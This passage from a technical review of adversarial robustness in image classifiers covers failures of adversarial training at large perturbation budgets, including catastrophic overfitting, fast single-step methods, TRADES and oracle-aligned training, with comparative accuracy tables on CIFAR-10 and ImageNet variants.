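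Dong and colleagues used such curves in December 2019 to compare eight ImageNet models, including the denoising network and a released logit-pairing model, on 1,000 random validation images. They tested targeted and untargeted attacks, with and without access to the weights. Adversarially trained models were the most robust overall, but which of two defences was more robust could depend on the budget or the number of attack steps. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) uses the same kind of curve for later models.

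Rankings at 4/255 are a poor substitute for tests at larger budgets. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, examined how the ranking of robust models changes when the ℓ∞ budget differs from RobustBench's. All 10 of their ImageNet models shifted by at least two places. The model that leads at 4/255 may therefore not lead at 16/255.

Recent work reports much higher accuracies at 16/255, but under weaker attacks. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) places a set of small filters in front of an ordinary, unchanged ImageNet classifier and picks one filter at random for each prediction. Guesmi and Shafique trained the filters so that the gradients through different filters point in different directions, which makes it hard to find one alteration that works against all of them. With a vision transformer as the classifier, clean accuracy was 80.5%, and accuracy under PGD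 was 74.7% at 4/255, 68.3% at 8/255 and 63.0% at 16/255.

The attacker in these tests had the classifier's weights but did not know about the filters. In effect, this is a transfer attack from the bare classifier to the defended system, and Guesmi and Shafique themselves say that the results are an upper bound on robustness. They also tested attackers who knew about the filters and averaged the gradient over several random choices of filter at each step:

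| Attack on the filtered vision transformer | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaware of the filters | 74.7% | 68.3% | 63.0% |
| Aware, average of 5 gradients | 57.6% | 37.5% | not reported |
| Aware, average of 10 gradients | 44.4% | 24.8% | not reported |
| Aware, average of 20 gradients | 38.6% | 18.5% | not reported |

At 8/255, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 18.5% when the attacker knew about the filters. Nobody ran this aware attack at 16/255, but every alteration within 8/255 is also within 16/255, so an attacker with the larger budget can do at least as much damage. The true robust accuracy at 16/255 is therefore at most about 18.5%, and the reported 63.0% is at least 44 points too high.

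Testing with an unaware attack does not distinguish a good version of this defence from a bad one. When Guesmi and Shafique removed the two loss terms that push the gradients apart, accuracy at 4/255 under the unaware attack was 76.1%, slightly higher than with the full method. Under an aware attack, accuracy was 8.5%, compared with 56.7% for the full method. The 18.5% is probably too high, since doubling the number of averaged gradients from 10 to 20 still lowered accuracy at 8/255 by 6.3 points.

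## Why training fails as the budget grows

The ImageNet networks trained at 16/255, with 10 to 30 attack steps per image, kept only 6% to 8% accuracy under untargeted attacks at the same budget, so training at a large budget does not guarantee robustness at that budget. The training attack can become too weak, training can stall with the network giving every image the same prediction, or clean accuracy can fall a long way for a modest gain in robustness.

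Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, where experiments take less compute. Researchers have checked parts of it on ImageNet, mainly the weak training attack and one remedy for it. The main study of stalled training used only MNIST and CIFAR-10. Budgets in this section are ℓ∞, and attacks are white-box and untargeted unless stated otherwise.

### How a single-step attack stops working

FGSM's single step to the edge of the budget lands on the maximum if the loss is linear, but it can overshoot if the loss is curved. Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction is 1 + 0.5t − 0.0625t², where t is the distance moved in units of 1/255. The loss peaks at 2 when t = 4 and falls back to 1 when t = 8. With a budget of 4/255, FGSM reaches the peak. With a budget of 8/255, the network trains on a point that is no harder than the original image. The gap between the loss and its linear approximation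 at the original image quadruples when the budget doubles, from 1 at t = 4 to 4 at t = 8.

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden collapse that starts from this kind of overshooting. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe how it unfolds during FGSM training:

1. Early in training, the loss is close to linear around each image, and the network is about as accurate under PGD as under FGSM.
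2. The network lowers its loss at the points that FGSM reaches. The loss between those points and the original images starts to bulge upwards, but the network still classifies the points in between correctly.
3. The bulge grows until the network misclassifies the points in between. FGSM jumps over them, while a multi-step attack finds them.
4. FGSM now produces altered images with a lower loss than the originals, and training on those images distorts the loss further.

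The collapse usually takes less than one epoch, and most single-step methods cannot recover from it. In a run from *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), it happened at around epoch 13. Accuracy under 10-step PGD dropped on the test images. Accuracy under FGSM jumped on both the training and the test images, because the network had overfitted to the attack rather than to the training images.

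The last step in the sequence also occurs on MNIST. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) tracks the ratio of the loss on altered images to the loss on the originals. During single-step training, the ratio first rose and then fell rapidly, until the attack no longer produced useful training examples.

A collapsed network can look robust at some perturbation sizes and not at others. Teymourian and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255, then tested it with FGSM. It classified 38.2% of images correctly at 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255 and 58.1% at 9/255. True robust accuracy can never rise with the budget, so the 91.3% overstates the network's robustness. Under PGD, accuracy was 0.2% at 3/255 and lower at the larger budgets.

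They also ran a check on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and full-size 224×224 images. They trained an 18-layer ResNet at 8/255 and tested it with AutoAttack at the same budget:

| Single-step method | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Added noise (N-FGSM) | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| Added noise and a penalty on abnormal examples (AAER) | 48.3% | 17.2% |
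| Adaptive step size (SORA) | 57.3% | 18.6% |

FGSM training also fails on large photographs. The collapse there reduced clean accuracy too, which usually stays intact when training collapses on CIFAR-10. The other methods avoided a total collapse, but none correctly classified even one in five images under attack, on a task with a tenth as many classes as ImageNet.

### How many attack steps are enough

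If one PGD step is too few, training can use more. Qin and colleagues trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 with different numbers of steps, then tested them at that budget with the MultiTargeted attack.

| PGD steps in training | Clean | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

Increasing the number of steps from two to four raised robustness from zero to 46%, but quadrupling it from there added only 0.2 percentage points.

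The threshold isn't always between two and four steps. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) reports no catastrophic overfitting with two or more steps, and Singh and colleagues trained robust ImageNet networks with two steps at 4/255. Step size, training length and budget all affect how far the attack gets, so two steps are probably close to the minimum at 8/255 and safer at 4/255. By the same reasoning, a step count that works at 8/255 may be too low at 16/255.

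### Measuring and penalising curvature

Qin and colleagues wanted to know what changed inside the network between two steps and four. They measured how far the loss departs from a straight line anywhere within the budget. Write ℓ(x) for the loss on image x, and ∇ℓ(x) for its gradient with respect to the pixels. Their local linearity measure is

γ(ε, x) = max over δ of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x) |,

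where δ ranges over all perturbations within the budget ε. The last two terms subtract the loss that the gradient at x predicts, so γ is the largest error in that prediction. It is zero if the loss is exactly linear. In the step-count experiment, γ was around 10 for networks trained with one or two steps and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more.

The measure also gives a bound on the damage an attacker can do. For any permitted δ, split the change in the loss into the predicted part and the error:

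ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = δ·∇ℓ(x) + [ ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x) ].

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, and the bracket is never larger than γ. Therefore

| ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) | ≤ | δ·∇ℓ(x) | + γ(ε, x).

So the loss on every altered image stays close to the loss on the original if both terms on the right are small. This holds for any attack, because the derivation doesn't depend on how the attacker finds δ. But the bound can be loose. In the earlier example, the bound from t = 0 to t = 8 is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, while the true maximum loss is 2.

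Qin and colleagues turned the bound into a training objective, which they called the local linearity regulariser:

ℓ(x) + λ·γ(ε, x) + μ·| δ*·∇ℓ(x) |.

Here δ* is the perturbation at which the linear prediction has the largest error, and λ and μ are coefficients. For each batch, a few gradient steps search for δ*. The update to the network's weights then lowers the clean loss, the prediction error at δ* and the change that the gradient predicts there. Under some approximations, a small γ also forces the predicted change to be small if the network is fairly confident in the correct class, so the last term is partly redundant. However, keeping that term worked better in practice, especially on ImageNet.

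This search still needs an inner attack, but with fewer steps. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network trained with two steps and only the γ term kept 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 0% for two-step PGD training. The first network's γ values were similar to those of a network trained with 20-step PGD.

The method also worked on full ImageNet at 4/255. A 152-layer ResNet trained with two steps had 72.7% clean accuracy and correctly classified 47.0% of the first 1,000 validation images under Qin and colleagues' untargeted attack. Ordinary PGD training with 30 steps gave 69.2% clean accuracy and 39.7% under the attack. Training took 7 hours with the method and 36 hours with ordinary PGD, both on 128 TPU cores.

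At 16/255, however, the same regulariser needed 10 steps and gave only 6.1% robust accuracy. Reducing curvature makes the training attack more reliable, but the bound suggests that the network must also become less sensitive to its input. Even if γ were zero, the attacker could raise the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, as in the linear classifier described earlier. For a given gradient, that increase is four times as large at 16/255 as at 4/255.

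### Adding noise before the step

Wong and colleagues' random start delays catastrophic overfitting but doesn't rule it out. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) found that this method collapsed at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 6/255 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Wong and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 networks had stayed robust at 8/255, so that budget seems to be near the largest a random start can handle.

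Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed one remedy, GradAlign, in 2020. It compares the loss gradient at an image with the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy, and adds a penalty that grows with the angle between the two gradients. The penalty keeps the loss closer to linear, but computing its gradient requires differentiating twice, which makes training take about three times as long as with FGSM.

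De Jorge and colleagues avoided this cost by changing how the noise and the step combine. Their method, N-FGSM, works as follows:

1. Add uniform random noise of up to 2ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the noisy image.
3. Move every value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Train on the result without clipping it back into the budget.

Clipping can cancel the effect of the gradient step. Suppose a pixel value is 100, the budget is 8 on the 0–255 scale, and the noise adds 16, taking the value to 116. The gradient step then moves it to 124 or 108. Clipping would set both to 108, so the gradient would have no effect on that pixel. De Jorge and colleagues confirmed through measurements that clipping reduces the step's share of the total perturbation and makes the training images more like images with plain random noise. Without clipping, each pixel value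 moves by the full step from its noisy value.

Without clipping, noise of 2ε worked well in most settings, but weaker noise left some networks open to catastrophic overfitting. At the end of N-FGSM training, the loss surface had none of the distortion seen with FGSM and looked much like the one GradAlign produces. N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with a third of the compute.

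Why noise helps is less settled. Teymourian and colleagues argue that FGSM always trains at the same distance from the image, so the network only has to lower its loss there. Noise varies the distance and direction, so the network has to lower its loss over a wider range of perturbations. This is a better explanation than Andriushchenko and Flammarion's earlier one, that a random start works by making perturbations shorter, so that the loss stays roughly linear over them. Their account can't explain N-FGSM, whose perturbations are longer on average and can reach 3ε at a single pixel value.

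### Fast methods at budgets up to 16/255

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, also varies the perturbations, but chooses their maximum size from an estimate of the curvature. Suppose that g is the gradient at the starting point and p holds its signs. If the loss is quadratic, then after a trial step of size α, with g′ as the new gradient, the step size that maximises the loss is

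α* = α / ( 1 − p·g′ / ‖g‖₁ ),

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. In the one-dimensional example, the slope is 0.5 at the start and 0.25 after a trial step of 2. The ratio is 0.5, so α* = 2/0.5 = 4, which is exactly where the loss peaks. If the slope has not fallen, the formula gives no useful maximum, and the method takes the largest step allowed.

In practice, SORA replaces the α in the numerator with a constant and caps the step at 2ε. It then moves each pixel value by a random step between zero and α*. As in free adversarial training, SORA gets g′ from the weight update with almost no extra computation. It applies the resulting estimate to the next batch.

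Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA with three other fast methods on CIFAR-10. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first, ATAS. It gives each image its own step size, smaller for images with larger gradients, because Huang and colleagues found that these images were more likely to cause catastrophic overfitting. MultiGrad, another of the three, computes gradients from several random starts and changes only the pixel values where the gradients' signs agree. The table gives each network's clean accuracy, then its accuracy under 10-step PGD at the budget it was trained on.

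| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATAS | 90.6 / 61.5 | 87.3 / 41.9 | 86.9 / 12.1 | 83.9 / 8.9 |
| MultiGrad | 87.6 / 66.5 | 80.6 / 43.3 | 73.5 / 36.7 | 74.9 / 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 87.4 / 66.4 | 79.1 / 48.7 | 69.4 / 37.5 | 61.2 / 29.2 |
| SORA | 87.9 / 66.9 | 79.9 / 48.6 | 72.2 / 37.3 | 67.7 / 27.1 |

All four methods worked at 4/255 and 8/255, so a test at 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, would not have revealed the failures. At 16/255, two of them had robust accuracy of only 0% to 9%, while the other two had 27% to 29%. MultiGrad showed no sign of failure at 12/255, but its robust accuracy fell to zero at 16/255 while its clean accuracy rose slightly. High clean accuracy at a large budget can therefore be a warning sign that training has failed.

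The comparison is somewhat unfair to ATAS and MultiGrad, since Teymourian and colleagues used each method's recommended settings instead of tuning them for each budget. ATAS's results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points at 16/255. Huang and colleagues reported that ATAS prevents catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet at several budgets, so it might perform better with other settings. But a method loses much of its speed advantage if it needs several training runs to find its settings.

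Ten-step PGD is also a weak test, so the figures of 27% and 29% are probably too high. For example, on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue, accuracy was much lower under AutoAttack. At 8/255, a network trained with N-FGSM had 74.9% clean accuracy and kept 18.8% under 10-step PGD, but only 1.9% under AutoAttack. SORA's accuracy fell from about 46% under PGD to 36% under AutoAttack. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that even N-FGSM suffers catastrophic overfitting at larger budgets.

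Halving N-FGSM's step size raised its accuracy under 10-step PGD from 18.8% to 37.1% on PathMNIST but lowered it from 48.7% to 39.8% on CIFAR-10. SORA used the same settings on every dataset. At 8/255, it took the largest allowed step almost all the time on CIFAR-10 but often had to adjust its step on PathMNIST and ImageNet-100. Catastrophic overfitting may therefore be unusually easy to avoid on CIFAR-10, so a method that avoids it there at 16/255 may not avoid it on ImageNet at the same budget.

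### When training never gets started

A stronger training attack can cause the opposite problem, in which the network gets stuck at a constant prediction, as the smallest MNIST networks did in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-10, giving all ten classes equal probability keeps the loss at ln 10, about 2.3, whatever the attacker does. To do better, the network has to use features of the image, but those features are fragile early in training, and a strong attack can manipulate them to push the loss above 2.3.

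Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* that PGD training on MNIST failed to lower the training loss at budgets above about 0.35 on a 0–1 pixel scale. They saw the same problem at large budgets on CIFAR-10. The loss stayed high even on the training images, so the problem was not poor generalisation to new images. Trying other architectures, optimisers, learning rates, standard initialisations and PGD settings made little difference.

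Starting from the weights of a network already trained at a smaller budget did work. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 150 epochs, then at 16/255 or 32/255 for just 5 more. The table gives accuracy under 200-step PGD, with an existing network trained at 8/255 as the baseline.

| Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 only (baseline) | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
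| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Raising the training budget to 16/255 increased accuracy at that budget by 14 points and lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. The network trained at 32/255 is much less useful, because it misclassifies two thirds of unaltered images and its 16% accuracy at 32/255 is only 6 points better than a constant prediction. Training at a larger budget worked better on MNIST, where a network trained at 0.4 had 98% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy at 0.4, compared with 15% robust accuracy at 0.4 for the baseline trained at 0.3.

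Starting from a normally trained network did not help. Singh and colleagues found that it made training easier on ImageNet, but they trained at only 4/255, where the network's features may need to change less.

To explain the result, Shaeiri and colleagues plotted the worst-case loss on MNIST along the straight line between the initial and final weights. When training started from random weights, the curve was convex at small budgets but became non-convex as the budget grew. When it started from the weights of a robust network, the curve was close to convex even at the larger budget. These plots are suggestive at best, because training doesn't follow a straight line, and the line is only one slice through a space with millions of dimensions.

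A low training loss can also be misleading. Shaeiri and colleagues got networks to train on MNIST at perturbation budgets of 0.5 and above, where no classifier can beat chance. If the training loss falls at those budgets, the training attack must be missing the worst perturbations.

A later re-test suggests that the gain on CIFAR-10 came mostly from accepting lower clean accuracy. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues tuned several methods on an 18-layer ResNet until each had about 80% clean accuracy, then attacked the networks with GAMA, a strong 100-step attack. At 16/255, accuracy was 17.8% with Shaeiri and colleagues' method and 18.2% with ordinary PGD training. Starting from a smaller budget makes training possible at large budgets, but does not seem to give a better balance between clean and robust accuracy.

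### Raising the budget gradually

Shaeiri and colleagues raised the budget gradually from 0 to 0.4 during a single training run on MNIST. The model reached 91% robust accuracy at 0.4, about the same as with the two-stage method.

In their training method, Addepalli and colleagues hold the budget at a quarter of its final value for the first quarter of training, then raise it linearly. With a final budget of 16/255 and 110 epochs, the network trains at 4/255 for about 27 epochs, passes 8/255 at epoch 55 and reaches 16/255 only at the last epoch. The fixed budget at the start builds robustness faster, and the slow increase keeps training stable. The schedule also saves some computation because the attack takes 5 steps in the early phase and 10 afterwards.

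Friendly adversarial training, from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), limits the strength of the attack instead. PGD stops soon after an image crosses the decision boundary rather than continuing to maximize the loss. A parameter τ sets how many more steps it may take after the first misclassification. Raising τ from 0 to 1 increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. The paper suggests starting with a small τ and a small budget and increasing both during training.

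On ImageNet, neither a gradual schedule nor a weaker training attack has solved the problem at 16/255. Qin and colleagues used a gradual schedule at that budget, and their run still failed. Xie and colleagues used a training attack that aimed at random target classes, which probably helped training get started. But because the targets were random, their networks rarely trained on the confusions between similar classes that untargeted attacks exploit.

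### What a larger training budget buys

Even when training runs smoothly, a larger budget is sometimes not worth using. Addepalli and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with four standard methods at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. They measured accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255 and with GAMA at 16/255. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), an addition to TRADES, shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss before each update, so that the network ends up in a flatter region of the loss surface.

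| Method | Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| PGD training | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| Friendly training | 8/255 | 84.4% | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Friendly training | 16/255 | 75.3% | 47.3% | 22.9% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| TRADES with AWP | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.9% | 19.7% |
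| TRADES with AWP | 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.6% | 15.9% |

PGD training at 16/255 raised accuracy at that budget by 11 points, but it lowered clean accuracy by 16 points and slightly reduced robustness at 8/255. Friendly training had a better tradeoff, gaining 8 points at 16/255 and losing 9 points of clean accuracy. Even so, the best result at 16/255 was 26.7%, on a dataset with only ten classes. The fast methods that avoided catastrophic overfitting scored about the same under a weaker attack, so preventing this overfitting seems to bring single-step training up to the level of PGD training at most.

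A perturbation of 16/255 can make a CIFAR-10 image look partly like another class, so some of the loss in clean accuracy may not be an optimisation failure.

TRADES lost accuracy on every measure, not only under GAMA. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, its accuracy at 16/255 fell from 27.8% to 18.9%, while that of PGD training rose from 26.5% to 32.3%.

The most likely cause is the training attack, which doesn't use the correct label and instead maximises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. For example, a network might give a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". If one perturbation changed these to 0.99 and 0.01, and another changed them to 0.3 and 0.7, the KL divergence would be about 1.18 for the first and 0.19 for the second. The attack would therefore select the first, even though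 it raises the probability of the correct label. An attack that maximises the cross-entropy loss would select the second, which makes the network misclassify the picture.

Addepalli and colleagues found evidence for this when they switched the attack in their own training method from its usual cross-entropy loss to the KL divergence. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at 16/255 under GAMA fell from 22.7% to 21.2%, while clean accuracy rose from 80.2% to 81.2%. This drop in robust accuracy is small next to the 9 points that TRADES lost, and on SVHN the KL-based attack gave better results, so a weaker attack is probably only part of the explanation.

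The structure of the TRADES objective may add to the problem. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that the loss on clean images dominates in the first epochs, so the network at first learns much as it would in ordinary training. If the attack is too weak to undo this later, the network can keep fragile features and satisfy the robustness term only at the points the attack reaches. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) finds gradient masking in some networks trained with TRADES and compares it with the masking seen in logit pairing. The results at 16/255 fit this explanation, since TRADES kept 10 points more clean accuracy than PGD training but was far less robust.

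TRADES is still a reasonable method at the budget it was designed for. Zhang and colleagues developed it on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, with a 10-step training attack. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compares it at 8/255 with standard adversarial training that uses the same KL-based attack. Under a combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, TRADES kept 51.9% accuracy and standard adversarial training kept 48.5%. Their clean accuracies were 82.7% and 88.2%, respectively.

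On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues could not get competitive results from TRADES even at 4/255. When they raised the training budget for their own regulariser from 4/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy fell by more than 20 points, the same trade-off seen with PGD training on CIFAR-10.

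## Large perturbations that change what people see

Robust accuracy is measured against the original label for every image within the perturbation budget, even though the budget limits only the size of a perturbation and not its effect on what people see. An imperceptible perturbation leaves a photograph of a dog looking the same. A visible but harmless one might add coarse noise, but people can still recognise the dog. A label-changing one makes a person answer "cat". A classifier should keep its answer under the first two kinds of perturbation, but if the picture now shows a cat, "dog" is wrong.

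### What a large budget lets an attacker erase or draw

The extreme case is the uniform grey image described earlier. Black (0) and white (1) are both 0.5 away from mid-grey, so a budget of 0.5, or about 128/255, can turn any picture into that image. Mądry and colleagues raised this point because an earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. They took that result as evidence that the paper's FGSM-only test was unreliable.

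An attacker can flatten any region of an image whose pixel values span no more than twice the budget, by raising the dark values and lowering the light ones until they meet. At 16/255, this can erase any detail with a contrast of up to 32 brightness steps, such as a pale object on a pale background. The attacker can also draw a new pattern with the same contrast on a plain mid-grey surface. At 4/255, the limit for both is 8 steps.

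Qin and colleagues saw both effects when they attacked their own robust ImageNet network at 16/255. Their example is the first image in the validation set, a bobsled against a white background. The attacks added faint shapes to the white area and completely removed the kerb beside the sled. More generally, the attacked images seemed to have parts of objects from other classes laid over them. Qin and colleagues speculated that 16/255 is too large for the problem, because adversarial perturbations should by definition be imperceptible.

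They illustrated this with a single photograph and did not test it on people. The network seems to have misclassified the bobsled in it as a tench, a fish, even before the attack. Their definition is also stricter than it needs to be. If a change is visible but the object is still easy to recognise, a network that gets it wrong has made a mistake that a person would not. A budget should be judged by how many of the perturbations it permits would change the label a person gives.

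### Sorting perturbations by human judgement

Addepalli and colleagues built a training method around this distinction in 2022. They call a perturbation oracle-invariant if it preserves the label that a human labeller (the oracle) would give, and oracle-sensitive if it changes that label. Judging from sample images, they treat all CIFAR-10 perturbations within 8/255 as imperceptible. At 16/255, they found that some attacked images looked unchanged and others looked partly like a different class. At 32/255, the label changes so often that they saw no practical value in robustness to perturbations that large.

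Gradient attacks on a robust network tend to produce features of another class, whereas perturbations from attacks on an ordinary network look like noise, even at 16/255.

A toy problem helps explain the difference. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 90% of the time, and 10,000 weak features each equal 0.03y on average, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that averages the weak features is right more than 99% of the time, because the noise mostly cancels. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong label reverses the average, and accuracy falls below 1%, even though the strong feature has not changed. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right just 90% of the time, but the attacker can fool it only by changing that feature, which represents what a person would use to choose the label.

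Ordinary adversarial training does not make this distinction. In one of Addepalli and colleagues' examples, an attack at 16/255 makes a frog look partly like a deer. The network is then trained to classify the image as a frog, while pictures of deer train it to classify similar features as a deer. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the large drop in clean accuracy when standard methods train at 16/255 to this conflict.

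The label flips at a smaller budget when the image has low contrast, as expected from the arithmetic above. Many of the house numbers in SVHN have low contrast, so Addepalli and colleagues set the limit for imperceptible changes at 4/255 instead of 8/255.

### Oracle-aligned adversarial training

Their method, oracle-aligned adversarial training, asks the network to resist harmless perturbations but lets its answer shift on label-changing ones. It starts from TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) and uses the gradually rising budget described earlier. With a final budget of 16/255, it works as follows:

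1. Until the budget reaches 12/255, about three quarters of the way through training, treat every perturbation as harmless. Attack each image with the cross-entropy loss, and train the network to give the same output on the altered image as on the original.
2. After that, alternate between two kinds of batch.
3. In one kind, attack each image with a larger budget, such as 24/255, so that it probably starts to look like another class. Clip the perturbation to the current budget. Train the output on the clipped image towards a mixture of the outputs on the original and on the 24/255 version.
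4. In the other kind, search for a perturbation that raises the loss but keeps the image perceptually close to the original. Train the output towards the output on the original.

The target in step 3 is

α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ),

where δ is the larger perturbation and α falls from 1 to 0.8 over the last quarter of training. If the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.1 on the 24/255 version, then at α = 0.8 the target is 0.74. The network should still answer "frog", but with less confidence.

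In step 4, the attack maximises the cross-entropy loss minus a multiple of LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which measures the distance between two images using a network's internal activations instead of pixels. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues show in their *Supplementary Material* that the usual version of LPIPS, based on an ordinary network, could not separate harmless perturbations from label-changing ones, but a version based on an adversarially trained network could. They therefore compute LPIPS with the network they are training, using a running average of its weights, which also avoids training a second network.

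The table compares the method with the AWP baseline. The gradient-free column counts an image as correct only if it withstands both Square Attack and RayS, which query the network without using gradients. Addepalli and colleagues chose these attacks because the images they produced still looked like their original class. In every column, the budgets are ℓ∞ and any wrong label counts as a successful attack.

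| Dataset and network | Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Gradient-free, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AWP | 80.5% | 49.9% | 27.2% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Oracle-aligned | 80.2% | 50.9% | 29.6% | 22.1% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | AWP | 85.4% | 56.2% | 30.9% | 23.1% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | Oracle-aligned | 85.3% | 58.0% | 35.3% | 26.6% |
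| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | AWP | 62.7% | 29.6% | 15.0% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | Oracle-aligned | 65.7% | 30.4% | 17.2% | 12.0% |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | AWP | 82.7% | 57.4% | 42.5% | 28.9% |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | Oracle-aligned | 83.0% | 59.3% | 48.0% | 31.8% |

The experiment closest to full ImageNet uses Imagenette, a ten-class subset with 160×160-pixel images. The gains are modest but consistent, and they include accuracy at 8/255, where models trained with standard methods at 16/255 lose accuracy.

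It is less clear how much of this comes from the oracle-aligned steps, which treat label-changing images separately. With a fixed budget of 16/255 and none of these steps, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 had 71.6% clean accuracy. Raising the budget gradually increased this to 77.2%, and adding the oracle-aligned steps increased it to 80.2%. The schedule therefore accounts for more of the recovery than the oracle-aligned steps do.

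The oracle-aligned steps also lowered accuracy at 16/255, from 24.9% to 22.7% under GAMA and from 32.0% to 31.2% under Square Attack. The larger drop under GAMA, the gradient attack, would be expected if the network had learned to change its answer when the class changes, but an ordinary trade of robustness for clean accuracy might look much the same. Human labels for the attacked images could separate the two explanations, but Addepalli and colleagues collected none. The gap between the last two columns of the table is ambiguous in the same way, since gradient-free attacks may succeed less often because they are weaker.

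Even so, label changes cannot explain most of the failures. The gradient-free attacks reduced the wide ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.3% to 35.3%. If these attacks leave the class recognisable, half of all test images have perturbations within 16/255 that turn a correct answer into a wrong one without changing the correct label.

### How far apart the classes are

The opposing view is that the data don't force a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. If two images with different labels are no more than 2ε apart, an attacker with budget ε can move both to their midpoint, where no classifier can label both correctly. This particular conflict doesn't arise if all such pairs are more than 2ε apart.

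*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. One of its datasets was Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones. The last column below is half the smaller distance, which is the budget below which no two images with different labels can be perturbed into the same image.

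| Dataset | Closest pair in the training set | Closest test and training pair | Largest safe budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 (54/255) | 0.220 (56/255) | 27/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 (46/255) | 0.224 (57/255) | 23/255 |

Both safe budgets exceed 16/255. Yang and colleagues had to exclude three pairs of duplicate Restricted ImageNet images with conflicting labels and two very noisy images. They did not measure the full set of 1,000 classes, where similar dog breeds have different labels and the closest pair of images with different labels may be closer.

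From this separation they proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for such data, namely one that assigns each input to the class of the nearest image. If an attacker alters a CIFAR-10 cat image by up to 16/255, the result is still at least 54/255 − 16/255 = 38/255 from every image with another label, because the original was at least 54/255 from each of them. The original cat is at most 16/255 away, so the nearest image must be a cat.

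This classifier requires the labels of all the images in advance, including the test images. To show that a neural network could represent a similar classifier, Yang and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on the CIFAR-10 test set itself. It reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack at 0.031, presumably with the 10-step PGD they used elsewhere. They did not repeat this experiment on Restricted ImageNet.

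By contrast, a wide ResNet given ordinary PGD training without access to the test set had 83.5% clean accuracy and 43.5% accuracy under 10-step PGD at the same budget. Its accuracy under attack was about 93% on training images, so the network could fit the altered images, but its robustness did not carry over to new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed this gap. With TRADES, dropout raised robust accuracy on test images from 48.6% to 52.3%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies the main difficulty as learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

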